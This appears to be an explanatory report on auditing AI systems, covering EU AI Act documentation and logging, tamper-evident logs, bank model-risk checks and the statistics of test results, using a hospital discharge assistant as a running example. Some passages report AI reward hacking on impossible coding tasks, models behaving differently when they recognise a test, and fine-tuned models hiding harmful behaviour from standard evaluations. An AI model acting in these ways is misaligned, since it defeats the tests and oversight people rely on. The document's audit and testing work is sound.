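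| 2(e)–(h). Oversight, testing and security | An assessment of the human oversight the system needs; changes planned in advance; test procedures, data and metrics, including possible discriminatory effects; test logs, and test reports with dates and signatures; cybersecurity measures | Who signed the test reports, and was it before launch? |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities and limits; expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups; foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk; human oversight measures; specifications for input data | Do users supply the kind of input that the provider specified? |
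| 4. Metrics | Why the performance metrics suit this system | Would the metric register a single wrong dose? |
| 5. Risk management | The risk management system that Article 9 requires | Does it cover every risk listed under item 3? |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life | Do the dates match the software's own change history? |
| 7. Standards | The harmonised (officially recognised European) standards the provider applied, or how it met the requirements without them | Did the provider apply the whole standard or only part? |
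| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Does it cover this version? |
| 9. After release | How the provider evaluates performance after release, including its monitoring plan | Has anyone collected the data that the plan calls for? |

Annex IV doesn't mention prompts or retrieval sources by name, so an auditor should request them explicitly, even though a provider could hardly explain a generative system's design without them. The annex covers decisions less fully. The provider has to give reasons for its design choices and have the test reports signed, but no item expressly requires a record of who accepted the remaining risk or who objected.

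The file is meant for national authorities and for the outside bodies that assess conformity, so a hospital that buys a high-risk system might see only the instructions for use. The hospital can use the nine items as a list of documents to require in its contract, whatever the discharge assistant's status under the Act.

### Event logging under Article 12

The first paragraph of Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*).

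The second requires the system to be able to record events for three purposes: to help identify when it may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to help the provider monitor it after release, and to help the deployer monitor its operation.

Only the third paragraph lists specific fields, and it applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result.

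For every other high-risk system, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide. A provider could therefore log every draft and error message but not who checked the output, which is the field the hospital's auditor would want most. Technical standards may fill this gap. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval. Article 12 does not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

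### Tracing one claim to its evidence

Suppose the hospital's management tells the board that "a clinician checks every draft". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a similar claim, that a person approves every external email an AI agent sends. Before examining evidence, the auditor and the organisation have to agree on four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

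The hospital's claim might become: "For every summary that the assistant drafted and the hospital sent in March, a clinician compared each dose with its source and confirmed it before signing, as version 3 of the policy requires." The assistant's log, which the vendor's software writes, should contain the confirmations. The hospital's messaging system keeps a separate log of every summary sent. Supporting the claim takes evidence about all 10,000 summaries, because a single one that breaks the policy would contradict it.

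The auditor starts with the policy. It should define what counts as a check, state who may carry one out, and explain what to do about an error. A list of job titles is not enough. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes evidence of human oversight as a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Suppose version 3 of the policy has all of this and requires clinicians to confirm doses one at a time.

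The auditor then checks the interface by opening a draft in a test copy. Each dose appears beside its source, as the hospital promised, but a "confirm all" button works before the user has scrolled down to the drug list, which makes the policy easy to break.

The logs show that clinicians used "confirm all" on 6,200 of the 10,000 summaries sent in March, and in 1,400 cases they signed within five seconds of opening the draft. The claim is therefore false under the agreed rule, although a management report would show 100% compliance because every summary has a signature.

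The auditor then takes a sample of cases, some at random and some from the fastest signatures. The auditor compares the draft, the signed version and the patient's record, and talks to the clinicians. A clinician who signs within five seconds may still have checked the draft, because they may have gone through the same drugs with the patient a minute earlier. Corrections are better evidence than signing times. If clinicians regularly change wrong doses before signing, the control catches at least some errors, but any wrong dose that remains in a signed version is an error it missed.

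Gomez and colleagues distinguish a control's design effectiveness (whether it would manage the risk as designed) from its operational effectiveness (whether it does so in practice). The hospital's written policy would score well on design, so an auditor who read only the policy and the training records would have passed a control that most clinicians were skipping.

As Zhao points out, a record of a confirmation does not show what the person understood, and better software won't change that. Even if the hospital removed the "confirm all" button, clinicians could click through the doses one at a time without reading them. The auditor can establish from the logs that they clicked, but has to infer what they understood from corrections, interviews and watching people work.

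### What makes a log usable as evidence

A log entry is of little use unless the auditor can tell what produced the output. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) calls for strict versioning of datasets and models to avoid ambiguity as systems change. Each log entry for the assistant should identify the model, the prompt, the retrieval settings and the policy in force.

Time stamps matter because the verdict often depends on the order of events. In Zhao's example of an email that complied with the policy, the authorisation server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the sending at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. If the clocks had differed by a minute, the auditor could not have shown that approval came first.

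Completeness is harder to establish. If the auditor has only the log that the vendor's software writes, and every entry in it complies with the policy, the log for March may be complete, or the software may have failed to record one more summary that went out unchecked. The log would be identical in both cases, so the auditor cannot use it to determine which happened. Zhao proves more generally that if violations could occur without changing any independent record, no sound rule can conclude that the claim is supported.

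The remedy is a second record that the audited party does not write. The hospital's auditor should compare the assistant's log with the messaging system's log, looking for summaries with no entry in the assistant's log and entries there with no matching summary. If a needed record is missing, the right verdict is "undecidable", because a missing approval may mean that nobody approved the action or only that someone lost the file.

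Protection against later alteration usually relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing or removing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. A digital signature adds proof of origin, because only the holder of a secret key can make it but others can verify it. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a hash-chained log by altering it in 2,000 randomised trials, and verification detected every change. The protection added only tens of microseconds per event, so speed is not a good reason to omit it.

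However, an operator who controls the whole log can rewrite a hash chain from the beginning and compute new hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) suggests storing hashes with an outside service, which doesn't require revealing the sensitive content. A rewritten chain would then not match the outside copy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly relies on someone holding a later record or a periodic attestation of the chain's most recent hash.

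The other weakness is that a hash chain protects only what the software wrote, so it cannot detect events the software left out or made up. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's controlling software keeps about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. This is consistent with Nakrani's perfect score, because Nakrani altered entries after the log was sealed. A vendor's claim of "tamper-proof logs" therefore covers only later alteration.

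### Privacy, retention and a signed audit record

The assistant's logs contain health data, so the hospital can't keep them all indefinitely. Under the Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a patient complained after a year, the record of what the assistant wrote about them might therefore be gone, even though the system's documentation was still available.

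Gomez and colleagues give an example of an audit finding in which routine deletion removed key data before an investigation began. They recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, such as for 90 days. The hospital could likewise suspend deletion for any summary that draws a complaint. It also has to plan how deletion will work with a hash chain, since removing an entry looks like tampering unless the system keeps enough of the chain to verify the rest.

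Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, tries to reconcile evidence with privacy through a small signed record, or "audit capsule". It contains:

- the version of the record format, and pseudonyms that change over time;
- the type of risk, the system's risk scores and the action it took;
- a hash of the policy in force;
- the time and a deadline for deletion;
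- where someone has authorised it, a reference to an encrypted copy of the content;
- the service's digital signature.

Ordinary capsules hold no raw text. They also exclude plain hashes of the text, because someone could hash likely phrases, such as a drug name with common doses, and see which one matched. The policy hash lets an auditor check which rules applied. To pass off a different policy later without detection, someone would have to forge the signature or find two policies with the same hash, and sound cryptography makes both infeasible.

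SAGE also has a signed release record that links the model, prompt, tools and routing, and lists accepted risks, open findings, the approvers' roles and an expiry date. It combines a design record with a decision record, and any material change requires new signatures.

But the signing service is a specification that nobody has deployed. Eslamimehr also notes that a hash does not establish that the contents are true. If an approver signs a false statement, the signature proves only who signed it. For the hospital, a capsule could show that the service released a draft at 3:12 a.m. under version 3 of the policy. The auditor would still need the draft, the clinician's signature and the patient's record to find out whether the dose was right and whether anyone had looked at the draft.

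### What the audit report must disclose

Other people will rely on the audit report as evidence, so it has to explain how the auditors reached their conclusions. *Audit Cards* proposes a checklist for this. The report should identify the auditors' expertise and background, the exact version and components they examined, and anything they excluded. It should explain their methods, how to interpret the scores, and the assumptions and limits behind them. It should also state what access the auditors had, which documents they received, and how much time and computing power they could use.

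The checklist also covers the auditors' relationship with the company: who selected them, who paid them, what other interests they had, and which contract terms or confidentiality agreements bound them. These details determine who could edit the report. If a vendor can delete a finding as a trade secret, readers may assume the audit found no problem. The report should name everyone who reviewed a draft, describe the changes they requested, mark any redactions, and state who had final approval.

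Published reports fall well short of this. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced models, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, but only seven specified the auditors' access or resources. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but these mostly concerned people hired for comparison tests, not the auditors. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the work, so a reader cannot tell from a low score whether the evaluation was careful.

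None of the 20 stated what would make its results obsolete. The hospital's audit report could do so in one sentence, by stating that its conclusions lapse if the vendor replaces the model, the builder rewrites the prompt, or the assistant moves to a ward that still scans its letters. The report should also list each claim the auditors could not decide and the record that would have settled it, so that the hospital can start keeping that record before the next audit.

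## Which model-risk checks carry over from banking to generative AI?

Records can show how a company built and used a model, but someone still has to judge whether the model is any good. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, flag suspicious payments and estimate future losses, and a faulty model can lose a great deal of money before anyone notices. They have long had a routine, called model risk management, for limiting model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Most of this routine carries over to generative AI. The main exceptions are checks that require knowing how the developer trained the model.

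### How banks manage model risk

A bank starts with an inventory of every model it uses, including each model's purpose and owner. It sorts the models into tiers by importance, so a model that prices mortgages gets far more scrutiny than one that forecasts a branch's staffing needs.

People who did not build the model then validate it, checking that it is sound and fit for its intended use. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes developers as the first line of defence and validators as the second. The bank needs the validators' approval to launch the model, so validation works as an audit stage within the bank. After launch, the bank keeps reviewing the model. Its internal auditors, usually called the third line, check that the developers and validators have done their jobs.

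US banking regulators set out this approach in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. Its three main checks are easiest to see with a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

To check a model's conceptual soundness, validators examine the data, theory and assumptions behind its design. For example, a model built only on figures from boom years may underestimate defaults in a recession.

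In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's results with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, something is wrong.

Ongoing monitoring continues these comparisons after launch, because borrowers and the economy change.

### Choosing and adapting a base model

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who work at Wells Fargo but write in their own name, keep all three checks and work out what each requires for generative AI. Their examples of its use in banks include summarising customers' complaint calls, retrieving research for credit memos, and answering questions about internal policy.

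For generative AI, the inventory has to list uses as well as models, since the same language model could summarise calls or draft a letter refusing a loan. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rate the risk of each use by how much the business relies on the output, how much damage errors could do, how complex the model is, and how feasible the necessary controls are. An inventory can still miss uses that nobody reports. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* gives the example of an employee using a personal AI tool on a work laptop without the compliance team knowing.

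Banks often build on a language model that another company trained, so validators judge conceptual soundness mainly by how the developers chose and adapted it. They review published research on the base model's abilities, weaknesses and social effects, and ask whether it suits the intended use. They also compare it with alternatives, particularly simpler ones. A program that copies the most important sentences from a call transcript can't invent a figure, so the developers should have to show that a generated summary improves on the copied sentences enough to justify the added risk.

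Developers adapt the model by writing prompts or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data from the bank's field. Validators ask why the developers chose those prompts, the training settings and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. They also check how much text the model can take in at once, because a summary of a complaint call may leave out how the call ended if the transcript exceeds that limit.

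Data checks cover privacy and sampling. Pattern-matching software can find unmasked card numbers, social security numbers and email addresses. Testers also try to trick the model into revealing confidential information. To build a representative test sample, validators can use software to group transcripts by meaning, then draw some from each group. Otherwise the sample might be almost all complaints about fees, with hardly any about fraud.

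For systems that look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation), validators measure three things:

- context relevance, or whether the retrieved passages contain what the question needs and little else;
- faithfulness, or how many of the statements in the answer those passages support;
- answer relevance, or how well the answer addresses the question.

Separate scores help locate a fault, but a system can do well on all three and still be wrong. Suppose a policy chatbot retrieves last year's travel rules and repeats them accurately. The passage is on the right subject and the answer is faithful to it, but the employee is still given the wrong allowance. Someone also has to check that the documents are up to date.

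### Testing for invented facts and toxic output

Outcomes analysis changes more than the other checks. Banks can eventually check a credit model's forecasts against whether borrowers repay. No later event shows whether a summary of a phone call was correct, so someone has to compare it with the call. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest judging summaries on completeness, fluency and whether they misrepresent any facts. They warn that hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, can be subtle. For example, a summary may get the general trend right but the financial figures badly wrong.

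Even repeating a test is harder with a language model, because it often picks words partly at random and can produce different summaries of the same transcript. Validators can try to reproduce a result by recording all the decoding settings, including the random number generator's. If the results still differ, they should measure how much the meaning varies between runs.

Having people grade everything on several measures would cost too much, so the paper describes three automated ways to look for hallucinations.

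One method uses a model that estimates how likely one text is to contradict another. The method treats the transcript as true, compares each part of the summary with it, and converts the estimated likelihood of a contradiction into a score.

Another check is to have the language model summarise the same call several times and look for inconsistencies. If four summaries mention a $35 fee and one mentions $350, the $350 figure is suspect.

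A language model can also pick out the key facts in a summary, write a question about each, and answer the questions independently. An answer that doesn't match the summary suggests that the summary contains an invented fact.

All of these methods have blind spots. The contradiction test may miss an invented detail that the transcript never mentions, because nothing in the transcript contradicts it. Comparing repeated summaries misses any error that the model makes every time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore insist that people also grade a sample, to establish how far the automated scores can be trusted. (How much a sample of a given size proves is a separate, statistical question.)

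Validators also look for weak spots that a good average would hide. They group the test cases by subject or style and measure performance in each group. This might show that the assistant summarises calls about fee disputes well but calls about inheritance badly. In robustness tests, they swap in synonyms, add spelling mistakes or change the order of retrieved passages to check that the meaning of the output stays the same.

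Toxic output needs its own test, because a summary can be complete and correct and still use offensive language. Validators run a large set of outputs through a classifier trained to detect such language. If too much of the output is toxic, the bank can forbid use of the system unless a similar classifier screens its output. It would be better to use a different classifier for each job, since any language a shared one failed to recognise would pass the test and then reach customers.

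### Controls and second-line approval

Testing alone doesn't prevent misuse, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe six kinds of control:

- User controls limit access to authorised staff, who may need training first.
- Usage controls lock the system to an approved task and keep records of what people do with it.
- Human review requires a qualified person to read the output before anyone bases a decision on it.
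- Alerts warn users about the risks.
- Input controls block harmful requests or steer users towards prepared prompts.
- Output controls screen responses for toxic language and hallucinations, or limit their length.

These controls vary a lot in strength. Locking the system to one task prevents many other uses, while a warning works only if people read it and change what they do. Human review is in between, as the hospital's "confirm all" button shows.

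Before launch, the second line reviews the developers' evidence and runs its own tests. Validators check that the mandatory controls are in place and that the monitoring plan specifies measures, thresholds and actions to take if performance falls. They may also give the same prompt, with the same settings, to the development and live versions, since these can behave differently. They then decide whether to approve the launch. Afterwards, the bank periodically tests the controls and repeats its implementation tests. It also repeats the implementation tests whenever the model, its data source or the surrounding software changes.

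The paper makes a good case that each of the banking checks has a workable counterpart for generative AI. However, it gives no figures on how many faults its procedure catches or how often validators refuse approval.

### What a bank cannot check in a vendor's model

Most of these tests require only the system's inputs and outputs, which the bank has even when a vendor supplies the model. Some traditional checks also require the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns during training), but vendors share few details of how they developed their models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of petabytes of text, so access to the training data would be of limited help.

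The table draws on their paper for the replacements and adds what each one can miss.

| Traditional check | The problem with a vendor's model | What replaces the check | What the replacement can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the training data accurate and suitable? | The bank can't see the data, which is too large to examine anyway | Published research on the model, and tests on the bank's own cases | Faults in situations that nobody tested |
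| Did biased data affect the model? | The bank can't correct the data | Bias benchmarks, comparisons between groups of people, and screening of outputs | Kinds of bias that the benchmarks don't measure |
| Is the design sound? | The vendor discloses little about it | Reasons for choosing the model, comparison with alternatives, and review of prompts and settings | Weaknesses in the vendor's training methods |
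| Why did the model produce this output? | The model has billions of parameters, and its inputs and outputs are free text | Tracing each fact to a source, and tests of behaviour | Whether the model actually relied on that source |
| Can validators reproduce the result? | The output is partly random, and the vendor may control the computers | Recorded settings, and measurement of variation between runs | A change that the vendor made between runs |

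The replacement checks mostly measure what the model does, while the original checks also helped to explain why. This difference matters most for unusual cases. A validator who understands a credit model's equations can work out how it will treat an applicant unlike any in the data. With a vendor's language model, the validator has to test it on a similar case.

The bank's own test cases have one advantage over public benchmarks, because a vendor may have trained its model on the benchmark questions but not on call transcripts that never left the bank.

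Vendors update their leading models continuously, according to American Banker, so the bank's contract, like the hospital's, should also require notice of changes to the model.

### From SR 11-7 to "Super Intelligence"

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The agencies called it guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule, according to an American Banker article on questions left open by its replacement.

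The OCC began to relax its approach in 2025. It confirmed that community banks don't have to validate their models every year, as FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports.

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The consultancy Management Solutions says in its summary, *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, that the new guidance keeps the core of the 2011 framework but is less prescriptive and more closely tied to risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. Simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules don't count. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with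 more than $30 billion in assets.

They left generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, out of scope because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". However, American Banker describes how the output of a generative tool can feed into a bank's credit models and from there into its reserves for expected losses. In that case, validators of the credit model would have good reason to examine the generative tool as a source of data, even though the tool is out of scope.

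The guidance is not enforceable. In its news release, the OCC (2026) linked the change to its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden and stated that banks would not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. A federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile prevents OCC examiners from formally criticising a bank for not complying with any supervisory guidance, including guidance on model risk. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice, but the April text contains little they could cite on generative AI.

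The agencies still expect banks to manage the risk of tools outside the guidance. In a passage of SR 26-2 quoted by American Banker, they wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for these tools. They also planned to request information on banks' use of AI. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted in May that the responses might inform future supervisory expectations.

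Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that the umbrella group for state bank regulators published a guide for examiners in September, with questions, documents and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the guide could be widely used even though it is optional.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for the agency's examiners. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance left out. Its name is misleading because the OCC, citing a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies formerly called artificial intelligence, as well as their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term would therefore include an ordinary customer service chatbot.

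Like the April guidance, the OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no enforceable standards. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks still have good reason to read it, because it indicates what examiners may ask about. The OCC plans to update it regularly.

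The framework has 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has to act, and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Under the April definition, the rules-based agent might not count as a model, regardless of how much money it could move.

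*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors, such as whether an error can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, and what the system has permission to do. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. It may also authorize someone to approve the system at important points in its lifecycle, which would be close to a series of audit stages.

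The OCC suggests that some established model-risk principles may be useful for generative AI. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of model-risk work to the potential consequences, how quickly and unpredictably the system changes, and how much it relies on vendors. The rigour and independence of testing may also depend on how important the use is. This is sensible for minor uses, but it means a bank could decide that a system doesn't need fully independent validators.

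The OCC classifies model risk management as a form of control. It classifies internal audit as a form of assurance, along with testing, documentation and auditability, and vendor risk. Assurance is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. Under this classification, validation is a control, and internal auditors should check that validators do it properly.

### Did the exclusion leave a gap?

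The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance as making room for responsible innovation. The fullest defence of leaving generative AI out of the guidance is the American Banker piece on regulatory silence, which argues that the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework. Validators can fully understand a traditional credit model before launch, but vendors keep updating generative models and users keep finding new purposes for them, so full validation in advance is "nearly impossible". The piece adds that delay is also risky, because criminals can use AI to find flaws in a bank's software without waiting for approval, and a bank whose validation process keeps out defensive AI may be less safe.

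The other American Banker article accepts part of this. It agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and was slowing careful deployment, so the regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't fit. But it objects that they put nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask questions, and banks have to guess which answers will satisfy them.

The argument from speed is convincing for particular methods. A rule requiring banks to use one of today's hallucination tests could be out of date within a year. The argument is much weaker for the general principles, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied all three checks in SR 11-7 to generative AI without replacing any. A bank can also validate a system without predicting everything it might do, by restricting it to one task, validating the current version, and testing again when something changes.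 The regulators could have left the choice of tests open and still expected someone other than the developers to approve each important use.

The November framework partly fills the gap by giving OCC examiners a list of subjects to raise. It gives banks less direction, because almost everything in it is something they "may" do. Neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires independent approval, so if a bank let its developers approve their own chatbot, an examiner who objected would have to rely on the OCC's general expectation that all of a bank's activities be safe, sound and lawful.

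## How much does a passed test prove?

People who approve systems in banks and hospitals rely heavily on the tests those systems have passed. Suppose the hospital's auditors compare 600 of the assistant's drafts with the patients' records and find no serious errors. A sample of that size still can't rule out a serious error in one of every 200 drafts, and even the limited assurance it gives depends on the test being a good one.

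### From a test result to a safety claim

To conclude that the drafts are safe enough to use on the wards, the auditors have to assume that the test measured the right thing, that the cases resembled real use, that the graders scored them correctly, and that there were enough cases. If any one of these assumptions is false, the test doesn't support the conclusion, even if the others are true. For example, if the graders checked only spelling, even a million passed drafts wouldn't show whether the doses were correct.

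Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. AI developers face the same difficulty when they claim to measure "reasoning" or "bias".

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule). Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often didn't. On BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, the ranking by accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A good BBQ score may therefore mainly show that a model reasons well, yet it is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial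 model. A weak correlation between two bias tests doesn't prove that either is bad, since both may define bias reasonably but differently, but it does mean that an auditor can't treat a pass on one as a pass on the other.

Test cases also have to resemble real use. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites research in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict performance on real clinical records. An exam question usually presents the relevant facts clearly, while a record may list the same drug twice at different doses. The hospital's auditors therefore have good reason to test the assistant on past patients' records.

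Even small changes to a test can alter the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri in *Audit tools of the trade*. In this tool, one AI model acts as the auditor and invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another, while further models judge the outcome. One behaviour tested was reward hacking, defined here as using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. Scores changed when the auditor was given extra material, even though the target models stayed the same. For one auditor-target pair, the average reward hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. For another pair, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor could draw on a real codebase.

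Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied, so the problem may not be general. But an audit that reported only the 1.7 figure would have been badly misleading. Auditors who use such tools should try several set-ups and publish all the results.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently from how they would in use. If they do, a pass is evidence only of how they behave when tested.

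### What 600 clean drafts prove

Let *p* be the true share of drafts with a serious error. If errors occur independently, the chance that *n* drafts contain no serious errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less often than that. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

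For 600 clean drafts, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. At 10,000 drafts a month, up to 50 could contain a serious error before a clinician reads them. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditors would need about 3,000 clean drafts.

Now suppose they find three serious errors in the 600 drafts. Their best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%. The assistant might make a serious error once in 1,000 drafts or once in 70, and the test can't distinguish between the two. (This interval is two-sided, while the 3/*n* rule is one-sided. A two-sided interval for a clean sample would have an upper limit of about 3.7/*n*, so auditors should state which kind they used.)

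Insisting on a clean sample has a drawback, because good systems often fail. If the assistant's true error rate were 1 in 2,000, which is half the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 drafts would still contain at least one error 78% of the time. The auditors can allow a few errors if they take a larger sample:

| Serious errors found | Drafts needed to show a rate below 1 in 200 | Drafts needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
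|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 950 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 1,260 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 1,550 | about 7,750 |

Auditors have to choose the sample size and the number of permitted errors before they start testing. Otherwise they could keep adding drafts until the result happened to look good.

A builder can also get a lucky result by testing many versions. Suppose five versions of the assistant each have a true error rate of 0.5%, and the builder tests each on a fresh sample of 600 drafts. Each version has about a 5% chance of a clean sample, so the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. An auditor should therefore ask for the results of every run, including runs of versions the builder abandoned.

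Developers' reports often leave out this kind of analysis. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When the arithmetic fails

The 3/*n* rule applies only if each draft is independent evidence. Suppose the auditors took only 60 patient records and had the assistant summarise each one ten times. If a messy record causes an error every time and a clear record never does, the 600 drafts provide no more evidence than 60 would, and the bound rises from 0.5% to 5%. In practice, results for the same record would probably be only partly correlated. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of drafts per record and *r* is the correlation between results for the same record. With *r* at 0.5, the 600 drafts provide as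 much evidence as about 109 independent ones, and the bound is nearly 3%.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding out how much the assistant's output varies. They just can't replace more patients.

The rule also assumes that the sample represents the drafts the assistant will write. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, 27% of the benchmarks in the same review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever cases were easy to get. For a hospital, those might be recent records from the ward that volunteered for the trial. If that ward treats mostly straightforward cases, a clean result there gives no bound for intensive care.

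Even a properly random sample may provide little evidence about a small group. If 2% of the hospital's patients are children, a sample of 600 drafts will include about 12 of theirs. Twelve clean drafts are consistent with an error rate of up to 22%. Children's doses are often small decimals, which are easy to copy wrongly, so the auditors should take a separate, larger sample of them.

Attackers are a different problem because they don't choose inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a public chatbot produce something dangerous. A random test of 3,000 prompts would miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds the prompt can reuse and share it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) retrained several models to be harmful, and many of them looked relatively safe on a standard set of harmful requests. The harmful behaviour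 appeared only when the requests took the form that the attack relied on. For judging the risk from attackers, how hard skilled testers tried to break the system, and with what access, is more informative than a failure rate from ordinary use.

### Errors by graders

A clean sample may mean that the grader missed the errors. People get tired when they compare hundreds of drafts with hundreds of records. An AI grader doesn't get tired, but it may misread the same drug list that the assistant misread.

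The answer key can also be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes 12 defects in a benchmark of 102 tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. The hospital's answer key is the patient's record, so if the record has the wrong dose, an output that repeats that dose will pass.

An auditor measures grader error by having a second grader score some of the same drafts without seeing the first grader's scores. A third person, such as a senior pharmacist, can settle disagreements. The study *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) includes similar checks. An automated detector and human readers agreed on 80 of 97 outputs (82%). When a person re-read another 48 outputs blind, the labels matched on 44 (92%).

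Raw agreement can be deceptive because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the 48 outputs it was 0.85, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.97. Correcting for chance is essential when errors are rare. If three of the hospital's 600 drafts contain a serious error, a grader who approves every draft without reading it will agree with a perfect grader 99.5% of the time, but kappa will be 0.

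Agreement statistics are also hard to interpret when nearly all the scores are alike. Slater and colleagues measured agreement among three AI judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa. Agreement was moderate on the target's behaviour, at 0.63 to 0.75, but no higher than 0.15 on how realistic the scenarios were. Slater and colleagues attribute the low figure mostly to the narrow range of the realism scores rather than to real disagreement.

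For the hospital, the most useful number is the share of serious errors that the grader catches. Double-scoring a random sample of 100 drafts won't measure it, because at an error rate of 0.5% most such samples contain no errors. The auditor could have a pharmacist insert wrong doses into 50 drafts and mix these with ordinary ones. If the grader catches 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. For 600 drafts that the grader passed, the upper bound on the serious error rate is then 3/(0.8 × 600), or about 0.63%. With a catch rate of 66%, it would be 0.76%. The inserted errors should resemble the assistant's own, since a grader may spot a ridiculous dose much more easily than a plausible one.

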